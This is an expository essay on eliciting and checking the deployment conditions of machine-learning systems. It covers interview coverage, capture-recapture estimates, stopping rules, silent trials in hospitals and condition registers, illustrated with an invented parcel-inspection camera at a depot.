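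Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and kept 26, which contained 30 studies of 43 techniques. The studies measured results in 50 different ways, and the reviewers could not combine the figures in a meta-analysis. They looked instead for results that pointed in the same direction, and arrived at 17 findings about four techniques:

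- interviewing
- laddering, in which the interviewer builds a tree of categories from the person's answers
- sorting, in which people arrange items into groups
- protocol analysis, in which people think aloud as they work through a case

Each finding rests on few studies. *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, added nine publications, but only three contributed to the combined results. For example, two publications supported the finding that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting, and one found no difference.

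Writers on tacit knowledge favour observation instead. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo report in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection* that Beyer and Holtzblatt, who developed contextual inquiry, consider traditional interviews inadequate because someone who has mastered a job may be poor at teaching it.

The experiments mostly didn't test what the field researchers care about, so the two sides conflict little. None of the 17 findings is about watching people at work. Thinking aloud comes closest, but it still depends on words, and Carrizo and colleagues advise against it for people who find their knowledge hard to explain. Its poor results are therefore little evidence against following a loader through a night shift.

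The people and settings also differed from those in a real workplace. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López examined five experiments that compared kinds of interview. All five took place in laboratories, and their limitations included role-playing, a single session and a single interviewee. Dieste and colleagues noticed that one experiment whose informants had little experience of the subject tended to find no difference between techniques.

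Most importantly, the experiments could not count what people left unsaid. Browne and Rogich's *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (2001) counted the requirements that users mentioned when describing what they wanted from an online grocery shop. In Pitts and Browne's *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* (1998), professional analysts questioned a "user" who gave prepared answers from note cards. An analyst could score well by eliciting those answers, but no question could bring out a fact that wasn't on the cards.

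So structured interviews may get more out of people than unstructured ones, and people may still leave out things an observer would see. The case for observation has even less experimental support, though. Carrizo and colleagues rated 15 techniques, including observation, against 16 features of a project, such as how well the informants can explain their work. Of the 240 ratings, they found experimental support for 17 and expert opinion for 80, and supplied the other 143 from their own reasoning. They report that choosing techniques with the resulting framework captured more information. This is some evidence for mixing methods, but it doesn't show how much observation contributed.

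It also isn't clear that structuring interviews helps much with tacit knowledge. Reichental (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Interview Techniques*, surveyed practitioners about small software projects in which the experts' knowledge was tacit. Neither interview structure nor question specificity had a strong effect. The results weakly favoured more structured interviews and less specific questions, but the sample was small and the rating scales were unvalidated.

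When structure does help, it may be because it supplies topics. Aranda and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru, on how businesses allocate money, in which inexperienced students with a structured interview did better than experienced practitioners without one. The structured interview was based on an existing model of business decisions, so the students knew what to ask about. An AI developer can similarly use its sensitivity tests to decide what to ask operators about.

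### How much each further person adds

Coverage is the share of the relevant deployment conditions that elicitation has found. Suppose each operator has the same chance p of mentioning a condition, whatever the others say. The formula for seeing a rare event in n site visits then also gives the expected coverage after n interviews:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one person mentions the condition (p) | Coverage after 6 people | Coverage after 12 people | People needed for 90% |
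|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | More than 99% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 99% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 72% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 26% | 46% | 45 |

Six interviews are plenty to find a condition that half the staff would mention, but they will probably miss one that only one person in 20 would mention. A 90% chance of hearing about the rarer condition would take about 45 interviews, and few depots have that many people who know the conveyor belt well.

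Real workplaces have conditions of both kinds, and averaging p hides the difference. Suppose that half the conditions at the invented parcel depot have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.05. The average is 0.275, which gives 85 percent coverage after six interviews. But six interviews find 98 percent of the first half and 26 percent of the second, or 62 percent overall. The average overstates coverage because people keep mentioning the easy conditions after the developer already knows about them, and these repeats don't reveal the others.

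The interviews that Aranda and colleagues studied show the same pattern with real people. Eighty-eight analysts, mostly master's students, each had up to 30 minutes to interview someone playing a client with a battery-recycling plant. Each analyst then wrote a report, which the researchers checked against a list of 51 facts. Eighty-five analysts reported that the plant handled batteries. Six reported nickel, one of the metals it recovers. Only one reported that the distiller must switch off when its time runs out.

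The researchers give a count for every fact, so it is possible to work out what several analysts would find together if they worked independently:

| Number of analysts | Facts found | Facts found if each had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 96% |
| 12 | 90% | More than 99% |

The second analyst adds 17 percentage points, while the last six together add only 10. It would take about 200 analysts to have a 90 percent chance of hearing about the distiller's time limit.

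These figures measure differences between interviewers, not operators. Only three people played the client in all the interviews, and they had training and a checklist so they could answer any question. Real operators would probably add more variety. They would also leave out things that a person with a checklist would mention, so the figures don't show that 12 interviews will find 90 percent of a depot's conditions.

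The analysts tended to miss the same facts. They did best on the batteries and machines, which are central to the plant, and on topics closely connected to them. They did poorly on waste, paperwork and the individual metals. More experienced analysts missed much the same things as beginners. Aranda and colleagues suspect that people start with the central topic and work outwards, and can't easily jump to a distant one. If they are right, sending another interviewer with the same opening question will mostly produce the same list. Starting one interview with waste, paperwork or the cleaning cupboard might reveal more new facts.

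Who the developer interviews can matter more than how many. If people differ, the chance that at least one of them mentions a condition is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the invented depot switches off half its lamps at night. A day worker has a 2 percent chance of mentioning this, and a night worker has a 50 percent chance. Interviewing six day workers gives the developer an 11 percent chance of hearing about the lamps. Replacing two of them with night workers raises the chance to 77 percent without adding any interviews.

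Interviewing the same person again usually adds less. Aranda and colleagues mention that repeated interviews in their earlier work tended not to bring out new facts. A second interview could still be worthwhile if it uses different cues, for example if the interviewer has new questions after a site visit.

### Facts that get lost in the writing

Some of the omissions happened after the interview. To find out how many, Aranda and colleagues replaced the client with a recording that described everything on the list. Students could stop and replay the recording. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the same facts.

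| | Report after an interview | Report after the recording | Questionnaire after the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | 42% | 56% | 67% |
| Messaging app | 35% | 35% | 71% |

The messaging app recording included all of the facts, but the students' reports contained only 35 percent of them. Their questionnaires showed that they knew about twice as many. The researchers conclude that more information is lost in writing the report than in the conversation. The questionnaire may have overstated what the students knew, since a question can remind someone of a fact or prompt a guess. The samples were also small: only 14 students heard the recycling recording and 10 heard the messaging app recording.

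Even so, a developer can easily act on the result by having a colleague who wasn't at the interview go through the list of conditions straight afterwards and ask the interviewer what the operator said about each. This takes perhaps 20 minutes, while arranging another interview takes hours. In the coverage formula, p is really the chance that an operator mentions a condition and somebody writes it down, so better notes raise p for every interview.

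### Estimating how many conditions remain

The coverage formula needs a value for p, which the developer doesn't know for conditions it hasn't heard of. Capture-recapture avoids this by comparing two lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later checking what share of a second catch has marks.

In the invented parcel-camera case, interviews find 24 conditions and observation finds 18, of which 12 are on both lists. Interviews therefore found 12 of the 18 conditions that the observer saw, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the conditions at the depot, then 24 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 36. In general,

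N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of conditions on both, and N is the estimated total. The developer has found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different conditions, so about 6 are missing.

With lists this short, a small change in the overlap has a large effect on the estimate. An overlap of 10 would give an estimate of 43, with 11 missing, while an overlap of 14 would give 31, with 3 missing. Someone also has to decide whether "the hall is dim at night" and "half the lamps are off" are one condition or two. They should do this before calculating the total, so that the result doesn't influence the decision.

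A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two methods are independent, so that being on one list doesn't make a condition more likely to be on the other. In practice, conspicuous conditions tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. Imagine that the depot really has 60 conditions, 20 obvious and 40 obscure. Interviews find 80 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the obscure ones, while observation finds 70 percent and 10 percent:

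| | Obvious (20) | Obscure (40) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by interviews | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Found by observation | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Found by both, on average | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 36, which implies that the developer has missed 6 conditions. The true number is 60, so the developer has missed 30. Almost all the conditions in the overlap are obvious ones, which makes interviews look better at finding conditions than they are.

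The developer can reduce this error by keeping the two lists separate until both are finished. An observer who has read the interview notes will look for what is in them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate will instead be too high if interviews mainly bring out rare events and observers mainly see habits, because the overlap will be small.

No such calculation can reveal a condition that neither method could have found. Suppose the developer does all its interviews and visits in July, with staff who started work in the spring. It won't learn that wet parcels leave drops of water on the lens in winter. However many winter conditions there are, the lists will still contain 24 and 18 conditions, with 12 in common, because nobody could have reported or seen the winter ones. The estimate is best read as at least 6 more conditions of the kind that these interviews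 and visits could find.

The conditions that appear on only one list are often more useful than the total. If the 12 found only by interviews are mostly events that happen a few times a year, and the 6 found only by observation are mostly habits, the conditions both methods missed may well be habits that appear only on unusual days. The developer could ask a loader to act out what they do when snow delays every lorry.

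### Deciding when to stop

Most interviewers don't calculate anything before they stop. Pitts and Browne describe four rules of thumb from research on decision-making:

| Rule | The interviewer stops when | How it could fail at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude threshold | They have gathered what feels like enough | Twenty conditions seem like a lot, but there are 60 |
| Difference threshold | The latest information adds little | The remaining conditions are ones people rarely mention |
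| Mental list | Every item on their list has an answer | Cleaning the lens was never on the list |
| Representational stability | Their picture of the situation stops changing | Everyone they interviewed works the day shift |

Stopping when interviews become repetitive, a point social scientists call saturation, is a form of the difference threshold. Repetition is a poor guide to what is missing. Suppose a depot has 20 conditions, half with p = 0.5 and half with p = 0.05. After six interviews, 7 or 8 conditions are still missing, but the seventh interview will add fewer than half a condition on average, so the interviewer will probably hear nothing new.

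There is some evidence that the choice of stopping rule matters. Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, studied 54 practising analysts in a laboratory and found that some rules led them to gather a larger and more complete set of requirements than others. In their 1998 paper, they had proposed keeping analysts from stopping too soon by using prompts that make them build scenarios, find specific instances and argue against their own conclusions. They reported in the abstract that the prompts worked, although they had not finished analysing the results. Aranda and colleagues describe a later experiment by the same researchers, again with 54 analysts, in which specific prompts brought out more requirements than general ones.

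A better rule would take into account the harm that a missed condition could do. Let q be the chance, before anyone asks, that a particular condition exists at the site. If it exists, each person has a chance p of mentioning it. After n people have said nothing about it, the chance that it exists anyway is

r = q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

Another interview has a chance r × p of revealing the condition. If finding it would prevent harm worth H, and the interview costs c, the interview is worthwhile as long as

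r × p × H > c

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that supervisors at the invented depot speed up the belt when a lorry is late. If they do, each person interviewed has a 5 percent chance of mentioning it. After six interviews at €400 each in which nobody mentions it, the developer's estimate falls only from 20 to 16 percent, because most people would have left it out even if it happened.

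How long to continue then depends on the harm:

| Harm if the developer misses the condition | Value of the first interview | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €200 | Before the first interview |
| €100,000 | €1,000 | After 21 people have not mentioned it |
| €1,000,000 | €10,000 | After 67 people have not mentioned it |

A developer that stops when answers become repetitive would treat all three cases alike.

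If the developer can name a condition, it should almost always ask about it directly rather than wait for someone to mention it. Suppose everyone asked knows about the faster belt and 80 percent of them would say so. A single "no" then lowers the chance from 20 to about 5 percent, as much as about 31 open interviews in which nobody brings it up.

Open interviews are mainly for conditions that the developer can't name, so it has to use rougher figures. One interview might reveal any of them, so their values add up. If capture-recapture suggests that 6 conditions are missing, each with a 5 percent chance of coming up, and the conditions found so far would have cost about €30,000 each, the next interview is worth roughly 6 × 0.05 × €30,000, or €9,000. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the developer should continue, because €900 is still more than €400. If the likely harm is instead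 €3,000 per condition and the chance of each coming up is 1 percent, the value falls to €180, and it makes sense to stop.

The missing conditions may be less harmful than the ones already found, since people tend to report what has caused them trouble. But those conditions may differ from the ones that make the model fail, so the developer's tests are a better guide to H than the operators' complaints.

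The calculation also assumes that the next interview will be similar to the earlier ones, but the developer can choose a different kind. When interviews become repetitive, the developer should try another shift, site or method before stopping, since each could have a much higher p for whatever the earlier interviews missed. Finding nothing new in a night visit and a talk with the cleaner is a better reason to stop than finding nothing new in a seventh conversation with the day shift.

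Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to put a price on. In that case, the developer can decide what chance of missing a condition it would accept, ε, and work out how many people it needs:

n ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − p)

For a condition with p = 0.05, reducing the chance of missing it to 1 percent requires interviewing 90 people. A site with 15 employees has too few people to reach that target through open interviews, so the developer would have to measure the condition directly or prevent it. At the depot, the developer could fit the belt with a speed sensor, or with a limiter that keeps it from running faster than 1 metre per second.

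## Checking reported conditions and turning them into tests

Operators can be wrong about their own workplace. They may describe an old routine as if it were still in use, or assume that every shift works the way theirs does. Developers should therefore check each reported condition before building a test on it.

Suppose a night loader at the invented parcel depot says the night shift switches off half the lamps over the belt "around midnight". The developer knows from its sensitivity tests that dim light means longer exposures and more blur. It doesn't yet know whether the lamps go off every night, or how many damaged parcels pass the camera while they are off.

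### Checking reports against logs and sensor records

The developer installs a trial camera for four weeks. With every picture, the camera saves the exposure time, which is 0.004 seconds with all the lamps on and 0.008 seconds with half of them off. The records show the longer exposure on all 28 nights, starting at 10 p.m., when the night shift begins, so the loader was right about the lamps but wrong about the time. They also show a longer exposure for 20 minutes one afternoon, which nobody had mentioned. The maintenance engineer remembers that two lamps failed that day.

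The developer needed both the loader's account and the camera's records. The loader knew that somebody had switched off the lamps but had the wrong time. The records alone couldn't establish that cause, because dust on the lens could also lengthen the exposure.

Logs need checking too. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. The hospital's system stored every change to an appointment as a separate entry, so the researchers had to work out from 300,862 entries whether each patient had come. To check their method, they looked up 329 appointments by hand. The overlap between the two sets of results was only 59 percent at first, and 99.7 percent after corrections. A developer who trusted the first version might have decided that the booking staff were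 wrong about how many patients missed appointments.

Checking a report can also expose the person who made it. Anyone with the camera's records and the staff rota can see who was working when the lamps went off. Before collecting the records, the developer should get the depot's agreement that managers won't use them to discipline staff.

### What silent trials have found

In a silent trial, also called a "shadow trial", the system runs on live inputs at the place of use, but nobody acts on its outputs. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence about performance and safety a major gap. A silent trial can reveal conditions that a tidy test set leaves out, because the inputs arrive as they do in real use. For example, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis-prediction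 system that was tested silently in two emergency departments, partly because live clinical notes may be missing or incomplete.

Most of the published examples come from hospitals. An early one, *The silent trial* (2022), reports on a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. Whoever exported the scans probably knew about the new format and had no reason to mention it.

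The Zurich researchers ran their silent trial for 13 months, on 5,882 appointments. The AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, which they attribute partly to changes in the data. One of the strongest signs that a patient would miss an appointment was the entry "None Given" where staff should have recorded the reason for it. This entry appeared in about 13 to 15 percent of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but in 5 to 6 percent by 2023. McMahon and colleagues don't say why it became rarer. The booking staff might know, and a developer who saw the change in the log could ask them when they started filling in the reason.

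A language model can lose accuracy in the same way. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects on 263 older notes, but 0.72 on 884 new notes in a three-month silent trial in 2025.

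The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second also covers whether the clinician blamed the immunotherapy and how certain the clinician was. But the system had scored at least 0.92 on each of these in the earlier test, so much of the drop is probably real. The researchers had expected a drop and attribute it to changes in how clinicians write notes and in the mix of patients.

Grouping a trial's results by month makes it easier to see when a model starts to get worse, which a single score for the whole trial can hide. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial in 2024 of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay in a children's hospital. The trial covered 1,052 admissions, and the researchers grouped the results by month.

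These few cases can't show how often silent trials reveal a problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Silent trials were one type of study among them. Most of the direct evidence came from high-income countries, and radiology was over-represented.

At the invented depot, the trial camera can run silently for the same four weeks. To find out what the model misses, somebody has to inspect parcels by hand without seeing the model's flags. If the model detects a share p of n damaged parcels, the true rate probably lies within about

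p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 damaged parcels and a detection rate of 70 percent, the range is 50 to 90 percent, which is too wide to be useful. With 200 damaged parcels, it is 64 to 76 percent. But if one parcel in 100 is damaged, finding 200 damaged parcels means inspecting about 20,000.

The developer can compare the lighting more easily by sending the same 200 damaged parcels under the camera twice, once with all the lamps on and once with half of them off. The model detects 190 of them (95 percent) in full light and 140 (70 percent) in half light. Using the same parcels rules out other differences between the shifts, such as the plastic bags that are common at night. The model misses 30 percent of the damaged parcels in half light, compared with 18 percent when the developer only added the equivalent blur, because real pictures taken in dim light are also grainy.

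### Privacy, cost and the effects of acting on outputs

A silent trial uses real people's data without giving them any immediate benefit. The Zurich team obtained a waiver from the cantonal ethics committee, removed patients' names and replaced their identification numbers with codes. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the immunotherapy project, reports that the hospital's review board waived the requirement for patients' consent. It helped that the project team explained to the board that its use of the language model did not expose patient information. In the United States, silent trials typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the review board still has to decide whether the system is a medical device.

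This work mainly requires people's time. Running the immunotherapy system cost about $2 per 100 notes, but experts took about six months to prepare the labelled notes for the first test. Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues estimate that more than 80 percent of the whole project's effort went into implementation, such as connecting data and getting approvals, and less than 20 percent into the model and its prompts.

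A silent trial also can't show what happens once people act on the outputs. After their silent trial, the Zurich researchers had a member of staff telephone patients whom the model rated as high-risk. Of the patients in the group to be called, 21.9 percent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 percent of similar patients whom nobody called. Only 158 of the 274 patients answered, a number the silent trial could not have revealed. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4 percent against 26.7 percent), but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly notes that a silent trial can't show a reduction in workload, because nobody is using the system yet.

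A model becomes harder to evaluate when acting on its outputs helps. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays healthy and the prediction looks wrong, so the model appears less accurate the more infections it helps prevent. The developer could withhold the outputs for some patients at random and compare the groups, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model.

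*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also look accurate while doing harm. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors stop treating them, more of them will die and the predictions will seem correct.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a distribution map, D(θ), to describe the general problem. The map gives the data a developer will encounter after deploying a model with parameters θ. A silent trial samples the data before anyone acts on the model. If the developer retrains the model on data collected after deployment, deploying the retrained version may change the data again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such effects may appear only after the model has been in use for some time. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether acting on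 predictions changes outcomes, and explains how to monitor for this by repeating the test.

This problem is easier to handle for the parcel camera, because a torn parcel stays torn after the model flags it. But workers may still change what they do. Suppose loaders now pull badly crushed parcels off the belt before they reach the camera. Once the loaders trust the camera, they may stop, and the model will receive images of kinds of damage that were rare in the silent trial. The developer should repeat the hand inspection a few weeks after workers start acting on the flags.

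### The condition register

Developers often lose track of what they have learned about a site. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of how to monitor machine-learning systems using information about their surroundings. They report that engineers often record their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them. A condition register keeps this information in one place. It can be a spreadsheet with one row for each condition and nine columns. This is the row for the lamps at the invented depot, set out vertically:

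| Column | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | What changes, in units somebody can measure | Light at the camera, measured by exposure time |
| Range | The lowest and highest values found | 0.004 seconds (all lamps) to 0.008 seconds (half the lamps) |
| Frequency | How often it happens, and the share of important cases affected | Every night from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.; 30% of damaged parcels |
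| Source | Who or what supplied the information | Night loader's interview; four weeks of camera records; depot's damage records |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is, and what it leaves out | High for November; nobody has checked the summer |
| Effect on the system | The measured change in performance | Detection falls from 95% to 70% |
| Test | How to measure the effect again | Send the same 200 damaged parcels past the camera in full and half light |
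| Monitor | What will show that the condition has changed | Alert if exposure stays above 0.005 seconds for 10 minutes |
| Owner | The person who responds to alerts and keeps the row up to date | The night supervisor, by name |

The developer should weight the results by each shift's share of damaged parcels, because it is measuring how much damage the model detects. Suppose the night shift handles only 10 percent of all parcels but 30 percent of the damaged ones. Weighting by all parcels would give an overall detection rate of 92.5 percent, which understates how much damage the model misses.

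The test measures how well the model works in half light, and the developer can run it at any time. The monitor runs all the time and shows whether the depot is in half light now. It doesn't need to know which parcels are damaged, so it can raise an alert the same night, while customers' complaints may take weeks to arrive.

Some evidence supports watching conditions directly in this way. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. One model predicted which hospital patients would soon need intensive care. Over its first six months, it still ranked patients about as well (its AUC went from 0.82 to 0.81), but the risks it gave them were becoming unreliable. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out correctly, fell from 1.01 to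 0.88 in that time, and later to 0.71.

Across the four systems, worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. Staff could see missing inputs immediately, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks for one of the systems. The study covers only four systems and can't prove that missing data caused the decline, but it supports monitoring inputs without waiting for outcomes.

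An alert still needs somebody to interpret it. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale, or a fault in the data. Depending on the cause, the right response is to wait, retrain the model or repair the fault, and the statistics alone don't show which. At the depot, a longer exposure could mean that someone has switched off the lamps, a lamp has failed or the lens is dirty. The night supervisor can find out by looking at the lamps and lens, so the register needs an owner at the site.

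### Context specification

A register of conditions doesn't show which results matter to the people at the site. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for finding out. The process turns people's concerns into "constructs", which are qualities, such as over-reliance on a tool, that an evaluator can't observe directly but can define and look for signs of.

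The inputs are information about:

- the people who choose, use, oversee or are affected by the system
- its purpose and likely uses, including foreseeable variations
- the organisation's constraints and norms
- existing documents and logs
- the laws and policies that apply

The team then collects concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Next, it groups them and defines them as constructs. Finally, it traces how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people worry about, and what someone could observe along the way. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models can summarise documents and propose topics, but think that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people.

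The team records the results in a Context Brief, which describes the people, the workflow, the constraints, the decisions that depend on the evaluation, and what remains uncertain. The brief links each concern to a construct and each construct to possible indicators. It also separates questions the team can answer with a computer test from those that require watching the system in use.

The paper's example is an invented rail company with 1,000 employees. It plans to use an AI tool that ranks applicants for a safety-critical job, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. The concerns and constructs include:

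| Concern | Construct |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time, or create extra work? | Productivity |
| Do employees depend on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

As an example of over-reliance, the brief describes recruiters who are short of time and accept the top-ranked applicants by default. Testing the ranking model alone would not show how recruiters behave, so an evaluator could count how often they override the ranking and in which direction, and check whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application.

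The same steps would work at the invented depot. If a supervisor says, "We'll end up checking everything twice," the construct is extra work. The developer can measure it by counting the undamaged parcels the model flags on each shift and timing how long workers spend on them. Without this conversation, the developer might have measured only missed damage.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test whether it prevents failures. They call for trials in real deployments, under ordinary limits on time, staff and money. They mention related work under way at Virginia State University. They also warn that the process depends on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date.

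The process also depends on what people think is important, which is a problem because nobody at the depot is worried about the lamps. Mapping the workflow might still bring them up, but the developer is more likely to ask about lighting because it has tested the model in dim light.

### Choosing a response for the parcel camera

The developer now has the numbers it needs for the invented depot. The night shift handles 30 percent of damaged parcels, so the overall detection rate is

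0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%

Missed damage rises from 5 percent to 12.5 percent, or from 50 to 125 of every 1,000 damaged parcels. Of those 125, 90 pass the camera at night. The developer compares four responses:

| Response | Assumption | Damaged parcels missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the light and change nothing else | The lamps stay off at night | 125 |
| Restrict the camera to the day shift | Night workers inspect by hand and find 80% of the damage | 95 |
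| Retrain the model on pictures taken in half light | Detection in half light rises to 90% | 65 |
| Keep all the lamps on | Staff never switch them off | 50 |

Restricting the camera is the quickest way to stop relying on it in conditions where it works badly. But this reduces missed damage only if the night workers, who would be looking in the same dim light, find more than 70 percent of damaged parcels by eye. The developer should measure what share they find before recommending the change.

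Retraining lets the night shift carry on as before, but it requires collecting and labeling thousands of night pictures. The new model might also do worse in full light. If detection by day fell from 95 to 90 percent, the total would rise from 65 to 100, which is worse than sending the night parcels to hand inspection.

Keeping the lamps on looks best, but it depends on what people do. If staff still switch off half the lamps for a share f of the night's damaged parcels, the number missed per 1,000 is

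50 + 75f

At f = 0.2 this is 65, the same as retraining. The developer should therefore ask why the night shift switches the lamps off. If the loaders say the glare gives them headaches, an instruction to leave the lamps on would probably fail within weeks. A small shielded lamp over the camera, wired to come on whenever the belt runs, would solve the problem without bothering anyone.

The new lamp could cause reflections on plastic bags, so the developer tests it with wrapped parcels before relying on it. The developer also keeps the exposure alert because the lamp can fail. Monitoring alone would have left 125 parcels undetected, but with the lamp in place, the supervisor can use the alert to know when to start inspecting by hand. The developer and the depot should agree in advance on the limit for starting manual inspection. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* likewise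 recommends that hospitals suspend clinical systems when required inputs are missing or performance falls outside set limits.

### When to start asking again

The new lamp makes the register's entry for lighting out of date as soon as somebody installs it. Other changes may happen without anyone telling the developer, even if the contract requires the depot to report them. These events should prompt new interviews or observations:

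| Event | Why the register may be wrong | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new site | The ranges and habits come from another depot | Start with an open interview, then use the old register for cues |
| A new model version | The model may react to different things, even if the depot hasn't changed | Repeat every test, including those that found no effect, and ask about any new sensitivity |
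| Changed staffing | Habits may leave or arrive with people | Interview new staff after a few weeks, and name a new owner if necessary |
| Changed equipment | Limits such as 0.005 seconds apply to the old camera | Measure again, and ask what else changed at the same time |

A new model version is easy to miss when another company supplies the model. Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues warn that a supplier's unannounced upgrade can invalidate earlier safety evidence. They planned to specify the exact version they used and retest it every week on a fixed set of labelled notes. They also planned to reformat notes to imitate new record templates, so they could test a template change before the hospital made it.

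Gradual changes are harder to catch because no single event prompts anyone to ask. At the Zurich hospital, prostate scans made up 2 to 3 percent of appointments in the training data and nearly 10 percent by the end of 2023. Each row of the register should therefore also have a review date. For the depot's lighting, the developer could choose June, because nobody has yet measured how much sun comes through the loading door on a summer evening.
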